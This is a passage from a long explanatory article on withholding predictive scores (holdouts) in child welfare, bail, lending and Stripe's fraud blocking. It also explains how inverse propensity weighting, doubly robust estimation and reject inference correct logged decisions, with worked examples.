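Douglas County, also in Colorado, introduced a similar score in February 2019 as a year-long randomized trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The county filmed some of the meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which went to teams that had the score.

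Caseworkers welcomed a score that agreed with them and moved on to the next case. They found scores in the middle of the range useless. One responded to a 12 with "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away by saying that it gave too much weight to old events or to a parent's drinking, or that it missed facts such as a family already having a social worker. In one case, they declined to investigate despite a score of 19. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no statistical association between scores and decisions.

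That missing association does not prove that the score was useless. The Colorado teams that Grimon and Mills studied also investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at similar rates, yet injuries fell. The point at which staff see the score may matter more. Teams in Douglas County were told to discuss a report and reach a view before looking at the score, while teams in the other county looked after hearing the allegation and then deliberated. An agency therefore can't assume that a holdout will do the same harm as one elsewhere, even with a very similar score.

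What people lose may also change over time. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. This was a technical accident, not a randomized trial, but it produced about 130,000 observations. With the score, staff investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports, and the effect faded after the early months. Staff may have stopped paying attention to the score, or they may have learned from it and applied what they learned in the afternoons too. In either case, people would lose less when the score was withheld. But if staff had learned from the score, the afternoon cases would no longer show how they decide without its influence, and would be worse training data.

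### A bank and two court systems

Hiding a score can take up staff time without making decisions worse. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) describes an experiment at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. For four months, credit committees in eight branches saw a default score for some randomly chosen applications. Without the score, they failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications, and either passed them to a regional manager or asked for more information. With the score, that share fell by 4.6 percentage points. The average loan size and the default rate did not change. Holding out 1,000 applications would therefore leave about 46 more undecided, and managers and loan officers would have to spend more time on them.

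For some applications, the committee had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, knowing that it would appear immediately afterward. Three quarters of the improvement came before anyone had seen the score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mostly by making it harder for committee members to avoid decisions they could have made without it. Hiding the score is therefore not enough for a holdout. Staff who expect to see it later may already behave differently, in which case the outcomes will not show ordinary practice.

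The Public Safety Assessment uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court or being arrested again, and a formula turns the scores into a bail recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the assessment in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 cases from this trial. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often with the assessment (standard error 2.0), but the share of people who had to post cash bail was nearly the same, at 25.6% with it and 25.2% without it. The judge's error rate did not change.

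Measuring that error rate takes some care. A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Nobody can observe needless bail directly, because the person did not go free without it. But its share of all cases can be written as

share who would stay out of trouble if released − share whom the judge released and who stayed out of trouble.

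Random assignment makes the first quantity the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels when Ben-Michael and colleagues subtract one group's error rate from the other's. The remaining quantities are all in the court's records. The method requires that the assessment affect people only through the judge's decision, so the people arrested must not know whether the judge saw it.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a larger trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties. The trial covered 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The judges were generally stricter than the assessment, and seeing it made them more lenient. According to the published counts, they released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they did not have the assessment and 23.6% when they did. Withholding it for 1,000 people would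 mean about 53 fewer such releases, with a 95% interval of roughly 37 to 69. Combining the rearrest rates for each type of decision gives 16.3% rearrested within two years without the assessment and 17.1% with it, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

The Utah result shows that the harm done by a holdout depends on which outcomes one counts. Withholding the assessment did not detectably increase crime, but it clearly harmed the people who had to find bail money or stay in jail. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

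If a score changes little, people lose little when it is withheld, but there is also less reason to withhold it, because ordinary records are nearly as good for retraining as records from a holdout. The case for a holdout is stronger when a score changes many decisions but does little measurable good or harm. The Utah assessment had little measurable effect on public safety, but it changed decisions enough to affect the records, since whether a person can be arrested again depends partly on whether they are in jail.

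### Who should go without?

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, apply the usual principles of medical ethics to holdouts, mainly with British health care in mind. They compare three ways of choosing the patients:

| | Random individuals | Random hospitals or districts | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence (doing good) | Doctors lack useful information about some patients, but later scores are more accurate | Doctors treat all their own patients alike, but care differs between places | Patients agree to go without, but later scores are less accurate |
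| Autonomy | Patients have no choice | Patients have no choice | Patients choose, and can withdraw |
| Justice | Selection favors no group | The draw may fall on unusual places, and care depends on where people live | Some groups volunteer more and bear more of the harm |

The principle of non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, limits all three. Chislett and colleagues argue that a patient's consent does not entitle researchers to expose that patient to serious harm, so some holdouts would be wrong even with willing volunteers. But they count the harm of having no holdout too, since a badly updated score can underestimate risk for the patients who most need treatment. On autonomy, they note that held-out patients can still have any treatment they agree on with their doctor. However, these patients lose information that might have affected the choice.

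Withholding predictions only from volunteers seems the most respectful option, but Chislett and colleagues point out that volunteers are rarely typical of all patients, and there may be too few of them. In child protection, asking for consent is hardly possible because families the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them. If the agency did ask, the parents with the most to hide might be most eager to go without a score, and the child who bears the risk would have no say.

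Even when everyone has the same chance of being held out, some groups can lose more than others. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score helped girls, Black and Hispanic children and children from low-income families more than others, so these children would lose more if the agency held them out. When teams could not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. When they could see it, the rates were similar. Some of these comparisons rest on as few as 23 children, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Even so, an agency should check how much each group loses as well as how often its members are held out.

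The central objection to a holdout is that it harms a few people for the benefit of others. Chislett and colleagues reply that without one the score becomes less accurate, which harms everybody, and that this harm accumulates. By the Colorado trial's figures, holding out 1,000 of 10,000 children would lead to an expected 34 extra injury admissions, while the score would prevent 306 among the other 9,000. The holdout would offset the harm it caused if its data kept the score from losing about a ninth of that benefit. The trial doesn't show whether the score would lose that much, because it measured the benefit of one score rather than how fast the benefit declines.

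The reply also assumes that the agency would keep using a bad score. If the agency noticed that the score no longer helped, it could switch it off, and people would be no worse off than those in a holdout. Noticing is the difficulty, and a random holdout helps with this too, because comparing held-out people with everyone else shows whether the score still helps. If the difference disappears, people no longer lose anything by being held out, and the agency has a reason to replace the score.

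Once a trial shows that a score prevents injuries, the next holdout is harder to justify. Doctors usually accept random assignment when experts are uncertain which option is better, a condition called *clinical equipoise*. That condition can hold before the first trial of a score, but not after such a result. The case for withholding the score then rests on the benefit to future patients, who may not include the people held out. Choosing a new group each time spreads the burden, but does little for a child who is injured while the score is withheld.

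### Can one trial serve later models?

A trial can reduce the need for new holdouts, because the people whose scores were withheld are already a holdout. The owner can train the next model on their outcomes without withholding scores from anyone else. The Utah trial, for example, left about 5,000 such cases. They are useful for this only until risks or practices change, and then the owner needs new data.

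It is harder to learn from an old trial whether a new model would help people. Ben-Michael and colleagues considered a simpler problem, in which an algorithm replaces the judge. When the algorithm would have released someone for whom the judge set bail, nobody knows what that person would have done, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even allowing for this uncertainty, they concluded that both the Public Safety Assessment and a large language model available in 2024 would classify people less accurately than the judge did.

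When people remain in charge, the effect of a new model also depends on how they respond to it. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, calculate limits on that effect from an earlier trial. They first work out what the new model would have predicted for each person in the trial, then make two main assumptions:

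- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.
- People rely more on a model that is more accurate for the type of case in front of them. This improves the outcome when the prediction is correct and worsens it when the prediction is wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has tested an old diagnostic model in a trial and wants to evaluate a new one that is more accurate for every type of patient. The calculation leaves out the trial group that had no model.

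| Share of patients | Old model | New model | Survival with old model | Possible survival with new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Right | Right | 90% | 90% to 100% |
| 10% | Wrong | Right | 70% | 70% to 100% |
| 5% | Right | Wrong | 90% | 0% to 90% |
| All patients | | | 88% | 83.5% to 99.5% |

The new model corrects twice as many errors as it introduces, but we still can't conclude from the data that it would save more lives. Most of the possible harm comes from the 5% of patients for whom only the new model is wrong, because the trial didn't measure how badly doctors would do when given those wrong predictions. A trial of several models could narrow the range of possible effects by including one that made the same mistakes.

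Hospitals can partly test these assumptions. If a trial included two models, they can look at the patients for whom only one was right. If those patients did better with the wrong model, the first assumption is false. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, since doctors may respond differently to a model they have never used.

The method also requires that a prediction not change the correct answer. This holds for many diagnoses, because a model's prediction doesn't affect whether a patient has pneumonia. It fails for a score that predicts foster placement or a heart attack if people use the score to decide whom to help. Zhang and colleagues' method therefore cannot replace new trials for models that change the outcomes they predict.

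## How can logged decisions be reweighted to stand in for a holdout?

Most organizations already have records of cases in which nobody intervened. These cases are a skewed sample, because staff or software chose them for a reason. *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects the skew by weighting each case in proportion to one over its *propensity*, the probability that a case with its features would receive the decision it did. If a certain kind of patient had a one in four chance of going untreated, each untreated patient of that kind counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar patients who were treated.

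A medical example in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* by Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) shows how badly raw records can mislead. Of 700 patients with kidney stones, half had open surgery and half had a less invasive procedure through a small puncture. Surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and the puncture in 83%. But doctors gave most patients with small stones the puncture, and small stones are easier to treat. The weights undo that choice:

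| Patients who had surgery | Small stones | Large stones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all such patients who had surgery (the propensity) | 87 of 357, or 24% | 263 of 343, or 77% |
| Successes | 81 | 192 |
| Weight of each patient | 4.10 | 1.30 |
| Weighted successes | 332 | 250 |

The weighted successes add up to about 583 out of 700, so surgery would have succeeded in 83% of cases if everyone had had it. The same calculation gives 78% for the puncture, so the weighting reverses the ranking of the two treatments. Both estimates assume that doctors chose between the treatments by stone size and otherwise at random.

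### Why the weights give the right answer

For the baseline outcome Y⁰, let e(X) be the chance that a case with features X receives the baseline decision. Let B be 1 if the case received it and 0 if not, and let Y be the recorded outcome. The estimate of the average Y⁰ is the average, over all cases in the log, of

B × Y / e(X).

Cases that received another decision add zero to the sum but still count in the number of cases. Among cases with the same features, the expected value of this quantity is

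E[B × Y | X] / e(X) = E[B × Y⁰ | X] / e(X) = e(X) × E[Y⁰ | X] / e(X) = E[Y⁰ | X].

The first equality holds because the recorded outcome is Y⁰ whenever B is 1. This assumes that a decision about one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. The next equality requires that the decision be as good as random among cases with the same recorded features, which a coin toss guarantees but human judgement doesn't. The calculation also divides by e(X), so every kind of case must have some chance of receiving the baseline decision, a condition called *overlap*.

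If these conditions hold and the log contains the true propensities, the estimate is unbiased. The same formula applies to a holdout that includes some people less often than others, if hiding the score is treated as the decision.

### Stripe's blocked payments

The payments company Stripe gives each card payment a fraud score and blocks those with high scores. Cardholders can't dispute a payment that never went through, so Stripe doesn't find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2015 talk about the system, explains that the next model therefore has few examples of fraud to learn from, mostly of the kinds that the current model misses.

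In a 2018 talk with the same title, Manapat describes a team that retrains its model after a year, with the same features and method, and gets much worse results. Manapat says that the main cause is the model's own blocking, although criminals also change their tactics.

Stripe's remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Each one stands for 20 payments, so its weight is 20. Payments below the blocking threshold all go through and have a weight of 1. In an example with round numbers, 10,000 payments score above the threshold, Stripe lets 500 of them through, and 300 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Another 1,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold.

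| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent | 300 / 500 | 60% |
| Fraud among all flagged payments | 300 × 20 | 6,000 |
| Recall: the share of all fraud that the model flags | 6,000 / (6,000 + 1,000) | 86% |
| Recall if the analyst forgets the weights | 300 / (300 + 1,000) | 23% |

Stripe uses the same weights to train its next model. The 1,300 real frauds in the training data count as 7,000, in the proportions that would exist if Stripe blocked nothing.

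In this example, Stripe lets through 300 frauds that it could have stopped, but it also lets 200 honest customers complete purchases that it would otherwise have refused. Stripe's *How we built it*, a later article about the system, puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000 and says that the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. By those figures, wrongly blocked payments are about as common as fraudulent ones.

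Two details affect whether the estimates are sound. Cardholders can take weeks to notice fraud, so Manapat waits about 60 days before treating an undisputed payment as legitimate. A criminal whose card is declined often tries again, so the attempts are not independent. Manapat advises making one random choice for each payment session and applying it to every attempt.

### Letting the riskiest payments through less often

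Giving every payment above the threshold the same 5% chance of passing uses much of the budget on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends a sliding scale, with a high chance of passing just above the threshold and a very small chance at the highest scores. The system records each payment's chance of passing when it makes the decision, and each payment that passes is weighted by one over that chance.

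To see the effect on cost and variance, suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 flagged payments are borderline, with 30% fraudulent, and the other 5,000 are high-risk, with 90% fraudulent. The total is still 6,000 frauds. If each payment passes or fails independently, each fraud with probability p of passing adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated total.

| | 5% of all flagged payments | 9% of borderline and 1% of high-risk payments |
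|---|---|---|
| Payments let through, on average | 500 | 500 |
| Frauds let through, on average | 300 | 180 |
| Largest weight | 20 | 100 |
| Standard error of the estimated 6,000 frauds | 338 | 679 |
| Standard error for the 1,500 borderline frauds alone | 169 | 123 |

The sliding scale prevents 120 frauds but doubles the standard error of the total, because only about 45 high-risk frauds now represent 4,500. It also improves the estimate for borderline payments, which is the one Stripe needs when it considers moving the threshold. A company that mainly wants to track total fraud would do better with a flatter scale.

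Stripe's estimates of precision and recall became unstable when the probability of letting a payment through fell too steeply as its score rose. If one payment in 10,000 passes at the highest scores, each one that does has a weight of 10,000. Stripe calculated both metrics over a moving 90-day window, and they jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Other systems learn the outcome only when someone investigates, so they randomize in the opposite direction, by investigating some cases they would otherwise skip. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes that insurers investigate claims at random, with a probability that rises from low but above zero for the least suspicious claims to high but below one for the most suspicious. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-quality system that automatically approves low-risk items, audits some of them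 at random, and weights each audited item by one over its probability of being audited.

### Missing overlap and very large weights

A fixed threshold eliminates the overlap that reweighting needs. If Stripe blocked every payment with a score above 50, none of them would have any chance of passing, and no weight could make up for the missing outcomes. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that when past decisions followed a fixed rule, it is easy to construct cases in which a learner never finds the best policy, even with unlimited records.

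Sometimes another source of randomness can replace random decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) deals with websites that always show the same ranking to the same kind of user. Standard estimators are severely biased on such logs, so its method relies on the natural variation in what users click. Blocked payments have no similar variation in outcomes, because they can't lead to disputes.

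Very small propensities satisfy the overlap condition but leave little usable information. A common measure of this information is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A log with 1,000 payments of weight 1 and one payment of weight 10,000 has an effective sample size of 1.2, because the heavily weighted payment determines almost the whole result.

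*Clipping* reduces variance by capping the weights. In the sliding-scale example, a cap of 50 would reduce the standard error from 679 to about 356. But the 4,500 high-risk frauds would then count as only 2,250, so the expected total would fall from 6,000 to 3,750. This bias outweighs the reduction in variance here because the clipped payments include most of the fraud.

In a more cautious version, Bottou and colleagues give zero weight to cases above the limit and then calculate how much those cases could change the estimate. If the analyst in the example drops the high-risk payments, the borderline frauds that remain make up 15% of all flagged payments. The dropped half could contain no fraud or nothing but fraud, so precision lies between 15% and 65%, before allowing for sampling error. To narrow that range, the company would have to let more high-risk payments through, because collecting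 more data in the same way reduces only the sampling error. When sampling error is the larger part of the uncertainty, the company can keep collecting data as before.

*Self-normalizing* reduces the noise that comes from chance variation in the total weight. If 550 payments happen to get through instead of the expected 500, weights of 20 make them stand for 11,000 payments when there were only 10,000. A self-normalized estimate corrects this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. This reduces the standard error in the example from 338 to about 214 under the uniform policy and from 679 to about 323 under the sliding scale. It also prevents impossible results, such as a fraud rate above 100%. However, it introduces a small bias, which shrinks toward zero as the log grows.

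### Adding a model of the outcome

An analyst can avoid large weights by training an outcome model, m(X), to predict the outcome under the baseline decision and then averaging its predictions over all cases. But the average inherits every error in the model. A *doubly robust estimate* starts with the prediction for each case and uses the weighted records to correct it. It is the average of

m(X) + B × (Y − m(X)) / e(X).

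The estimate is right on average if either component is right:

- **The outcome model is correct.** Among observed cases with the same features, Y − m(X) averages zero. The second term then adds nothing on average, even if the propensities are wrong.
- **The propensities are correct.** By the same steps as before, the second term averages E[Y⁰ | X] − m(X). This is exactly the error in the model, so adding it leaves E[Y⁰ | X].

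In practice, both components are usually somewhat wrong. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, showed that the bias is then the average of a product. If ê(X) is the analyst's estimate of the propensity, the bias is the average of

(m(X) − E[Y⁰ | X]) × (1 − e(X)/ê(X)).

For example, a group of patients might have a true untreated risk of 40% and a true 50% chance of going untreated, while the outcome model predicts a risk of 30%.

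| Estimated propensity | Outcome model alone | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 40% | 30% | 50% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 200% | 80% |

With moderate errors in both components, the doubly robust estimate is off by 2.5 points and each of the others by 10. In the last row, the propensity is so wrong that the correction overshoots, and the outcome model alone would have been more accurate. Both components can be wrong if the log omits facts that affected both the decision and the outcome.

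An outcome model can reduce variance even when the propensities are exact, as they are at Stripe. With plain weighting, the variance includes a term equal to (1 − e)/e times the square of the expected outcome. The doubly robust version replaces the expected outcome in that term with the model's error. For the patients above, the squared value drops from 0.16 to 0.01, so the part of the variance that comes from the weights falls by a factor of 16.

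The outcome model matters most when analysts have to estimate propensities that nobody recorded. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) compares estimators on five data sets with simulated logging. Inverse propensity weighting failed in 6.3% of the test settings with exact propensities and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones, while the doubly robust estimates hardly changed. A poor propensity model also made the effective sample size a misleading warning sign, because the logs that looked safest by that measure tended to have the largest errors. The simulation kept every propensity at 2% or more, so results could be worse on real logs with smaller ones.

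### Judging a policy and predicting an outcome

Much of the research on logged decisions is about *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how well a new *policy*, or rule for making decisions, would have performed. Analysts weight each outcome by the new policy's probability of making the recorded decision, divided by the old policy's probability of making it. Estimating the average Y⁰ is the special case in which the new policy always makes the baseline decision.

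Manapat illustrates this with a small invented log in which four payments went through. A legitimate payment with a score of 10 and a fraud with a score of 45 each have a weight of 1. A legitimate payment just above the threshold of 50 has a weight of 4, and a fraud with a score of 65 has a weight of 5.

| Policy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Block scores above 40 | 6 / 10 = 60% | 6 / 6 = 100% |
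| Block scores above 50 | 5 / 9 = 56% | 5 / 6 = 83% |
| Block scores above 62 | 5 / 5 = 100% | 5 / 6 = 83% |

Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but a large log lets a company compare any number of policies. The usual alternative is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two live systems and compares the results.

Unlike a policy evaluation, a predictor of the baseline outcome has to estimate E[Y⁰ | X] for each kind of case. Coston and colleagues stress that a person may use that estimated risk in a decision that no fixed policy describes. A policy evaluation can't show whether the individual risks are right. For example, if a fraud model doubled every small probability and its owner adjusted the threshold to match, the model would block the same payments, but its probabilities would mislead a reviewer who read them.

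If decisions were as good as random among cases with the same features, a flexible model can be trained without weights on only the cases that received the baseline decision. Weights help when data are limited or the model is too simple to fit every kind of case, because an unweighted model then fits best the kinds that usually received the baseline decision. Weights are also needed if the new model leaves out a feature that influenced the old decisions. In fraud detection, for example, payments that looked risky because of that feature are rare among the training cases, so an unweighted model would underestimate fraud.

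Testing the predictor also requires a correction. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which treatment removed 90% of the risk and a little over half the cases received it. The event occurred in 17% of cases, but would have occurred in 40% if nobody had been treated. A model trained in the ordinary way seemed better than a model of untreated risk when both were judged by the recorded outcomes, but the doubly robust evaluation ranked them correctly. Testing only on untreated cases gave inaccurate results because those cases differed from the rest.

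Comparing policies and training a new model also require overlap in different places. A policy that blocks payments scoring above 50 and one that blocks those above 62 differ only on scores between 50 and 62. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) therefore requires randomness only where the compared policies differ. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, explains that outcomes on which both policies agree add noise to the comparison but no information. If a company let through otherwise-blocked payments only when they scored between 50 and 62, it would save money and get a precise comparison of the two thresholds, but it would have no outcomes above 62 for training its next model.

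Reweighting old logs can sometimes compare similar policies more accurately than a new experiment. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, repeated a simulated comparison 10,000 times. Comparing the averages from an A/B test picked the worse algorithm in 27.49% of trials, while reweighting a log from one of the algorithms did so in 9.05%. The two reweighted estimates were individually noisier than the A/B averages, but they came from the same records, so their errors tended to go in the same direction and partly canceled in the comparison. This cancellation doesn't help when estimating baseline risk alone.

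### From surveys to search advertising

The weights come from survey research. Dudík and colleagues trace them to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, and the doubly robust formula to 1976 work by Cassel and colleagues. Surveys have a problem similar to that of a fraud log. Some kinds of people are less likely to answer, so each of them who does answer has to represent more of those who don't.

Dudík and colleagues applied the doubly robust formula to evaluating and training decision policies. In one test, they took data on about 3.9 million users of an internet portal, deliberately sampled the users unevenly, and estimated the average number of visits per user, which was actually 23.8. The typical error was 13.6% smaller with doubly robust estimates than with plain weighting. The gain was much larger in training. In a test on handwritten digits, the log showed only whether one randomly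 chosen label was right for each image. A classifier trained with plain weighting got 64% of new images wrong, while the same method with doubly robust estimates got 9% wrong.

Bottou and colleagues tested reweighting on Microsoft's Bing search engine. An advertisement had to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear in the prominent position above the search results. For five weeks, the system drew a random number for each of 22 million result pages and multiplied the page's reserves by it. The number averaged 1 and usually fell between 0.52 and 1.74. By reweighting the logged results, the team estimated how many advertisements, clicks and dollars each page would have produced with other reserves.

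Bing also ran a second group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the estimates closely matched the results from that group. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue. Manapat says that Stripe adapted its method from a paper on advertising by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook, a description that fits this paper.

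The Bing estimates assume that users and advertisers don't react to the change. Advertisers might adjust their bids if the reserves stayed lower for months, and a log from a period with the usual reserves can't show that. Similarly, a fraud log shows what happens when a few risky payments go through, but not whether criminals would send many more if Stripe stopped blocking altogether.

Swaminathan and Joachims searched through a very large number of policies instead of evaluating a few. Such a search favors policies that look good by luck. The estimate for a policy very different from the old one depends on a few heavily weighted records, so it is more likely to be far too good. To counter this, their method minimizes the estimated loss plus a penalty of a constant times √(variance / n), where n is the number of records. It also clips the weights.

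The way analysts score outcomes can also distort the estimate. If every loss is zero or more, a policy that never makes any of the recorded decisions gets a weight of zero for every record, and therefore a perfect estimated loss of zero. Rescaling the losses to run from −1 to 0 removes this advantage.

Advertisers and online shops now use these methods widely. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026), for instance, reweights advertising logs to estimate how much using location data improves ad selection.

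The Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN ran both a random recommender and a more selective one, so researchers can use its public logs to test the estimators against a known answer. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, used the random recommender's log from the menswear campaign to estimate how well the selective one would do, and compared the estimates with the selective one's actual results. An outcome model alone gave a visibly biased estimate with no reliable measure of uncertainty. Jeunen then combined three weighted estimates, one of them doubly robust, allowing for their shared errors. The resulting interval was 47% as wide as the doubly robust one, a reduction that would otherwise take more than four times as much data. The gains were smaller in the site's other campaigns, where the separate estimates were already good.

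Even an unbiased estimate can be too noisy to show whether a new policy is better than the current one. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, consider companies choosing which message to send each user. If the log comes from sending one of five messages at random, a new policy that picks a single message for each user matches the logged message in only about a fifth of the records. The noise in the estimate is then far larger than any plausible improvement, and a carelessly calculated interval can make every candidate policy look better than the current one when none is.

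## How can a lender learn about the applicants it refuses?

A lender sees repayment only for the loans it grants, so selective labels can affect most of its data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public records of 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012. LendingClub granted 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those borrowers defaulted. If it had granted every loan, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if all the applicants it refused had repaid, to 89%, if they had all defaulted.

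The two groups' records also differ. The file gives the amount requested for a refused application, but for a loan it gives the amount LendingClub granted, which may be lower than the request. An analyst who compares the groups can mistake such differences in record-keeping for differences between people.

Lenders usually train the next model on the loans they granted, so each model learns only from people whom the previous one rated well. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated 500 rounds of such retraining. When the model was tested on past borrowers, about 1.4% of the people it would approve seemed likely to default. Among the new applicants it would approve, the figure was 21%. Training on all applicants' outcomes would have lowered the figure for new applicants by six percentage points on average.

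### Retraining that goes as wrong as possible

Refusals can ruin retraining even when applicants never react to the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows this with an example with two types of applicant. Type A makes up 10% of the population and type B 90%, and everyone would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. It estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θ) for type A and σ(−θ) for type B, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When θ is 0, both estimates are 50%. Raising θ raises the estimate for type A and lowers it for type B by the same amount. The lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 50%.

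If the lender saw every outcome, the best setting would be θ = 0, because a higher value makes the estimate worse for the 90% of applicants who are type B. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender approves only type A applicants. They all repay, so the maximum θ best fits the lender's records, and one round of retraining moves the model there, as far as possible from the right setting.

The example is extreme because the model is too rigid to give both types a high estimate. A more flexible model could do so, but the lender's records would still contain no evidence about type B.

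### Training for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose including refused applicants in the training data and assuming the worst about their outcomes. Suppose the lender knows only that a refused applicant's chance of repaying, α, lies between l and u. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss if the person repays and ℓ₀ its loss if the person defaults. The expected loss is

ℓ₀ + α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀).

This is a straight line in α, so it is highest at either l or u. Valdrighi and colleagues replace the higher value with a smooth function that is always slightly above it, because smooth functions are easier to minimize:

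ℓ₀ + log(e^(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀))).

The loss for accepted applicants is still the ordinary one. If the lender knows nothing about a refused person, l is 0 and u is 1, and an estimate of 50% minimizes the worst-case loss. The table applies this to the two-type example, with a maximum θ of 5.

| Training data | θ | Estimate for type A | Estimate for type B | Log loss on type A | Log loss on everyone |
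|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's outcomes | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Accepted applicants only | 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.007 | 4.51 |
| Accepted applicants, plus worst-case loss for the rest | 0.11 | 53% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The model trained only on accepted applicants looks almost perfect on the outcomes the lender can check. The worst-case loss prevents the confident error about type B, but the estimate for type B is just below 50%, so the lender still refuses them and doesn't learn that they would repay.

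A lender can narrow the range between l and u by assuming that similar people have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance changes by at most 2 percentage points for each point of credit score. If 70% of accepted people with a score of 60 repay, then between 50% and 90% of people with a score of 50 would repay. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression, one round of worst-case training gives a model close to the one that training on every applicant's outcome would give. The maximum distance between the two models is proportional to the share of applicants refused multiplied by the average width of their ranges.

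A test of the method used simulated loans based on US credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, 100,000 people applied. Scores then rose for people likely to repay and fell for others, and they changed more for people to whom the model gave higher estimates. The worst-case method did almost as well as retraining on everyone's outcomes, and by the end the average range for refused applicants was only 16% to 24%. Training only on accepted applicants produced a model further from the one that full outcomes would give, and using the three most recent rounds instead of one barely helped. A doubly robust method failed completely, because a fixed threshold gives some people no chance of approval.

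To narrow the ranges, the lender has to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change from one kind of applicant to another. Records of accepted applicants can't show this for people below the threshold, so Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 2,000 random approvals and used them to estimate the maximum rate of change. The estimate was nearly twice the true value, but the final model's loss rose by only 0.001. The method reduces the need for random approvals, but a lender without expert knowledge of its applicants would still need some.

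### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Credit analysts have long filled in the missing outcomes with guesses, a practice called *reject inference*. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some people attribute any benefit to pure chance, while others see moderate gains. The dispute has lasted partly because most studies test the methods on accepted applicants, whose outcomes can't show whether the guesses about refused applicants were right. In *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* (2005), Banasik and Crook avoided this problem by using data from a lender that had accepted virtually everyone.

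Kozodoi and colleagues had a similar advantage, because Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way. The team trained models on the ordinary records with different kinds of reject inference and tested them on the random sample. The last column of the table shows how many loans would go bad if the lender used each model to approve the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

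| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans per 1,000 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reject inference | Leave them out | 0.798 | 239 |
| All bad | Count each one as a default | 0.668 | 314 |
| Bureau score | Label them good or bad by their credit-bureau score | 0.798 | 251 |
| Hard cutoff | Label them by whether a model trained on accepted applicants scores them above a threshold | 0.803 | 246 |
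| Parceling | Group them by score and assign each group a default rate, which the analyst can raise | 0.804 | 240 |
| Two-step Heckman model | Model approval and default together, to allow for unrecorded facts that affected both | 0.803 | 238 |
| Reweighting | Leave them out, but give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 0.804 | 235 |
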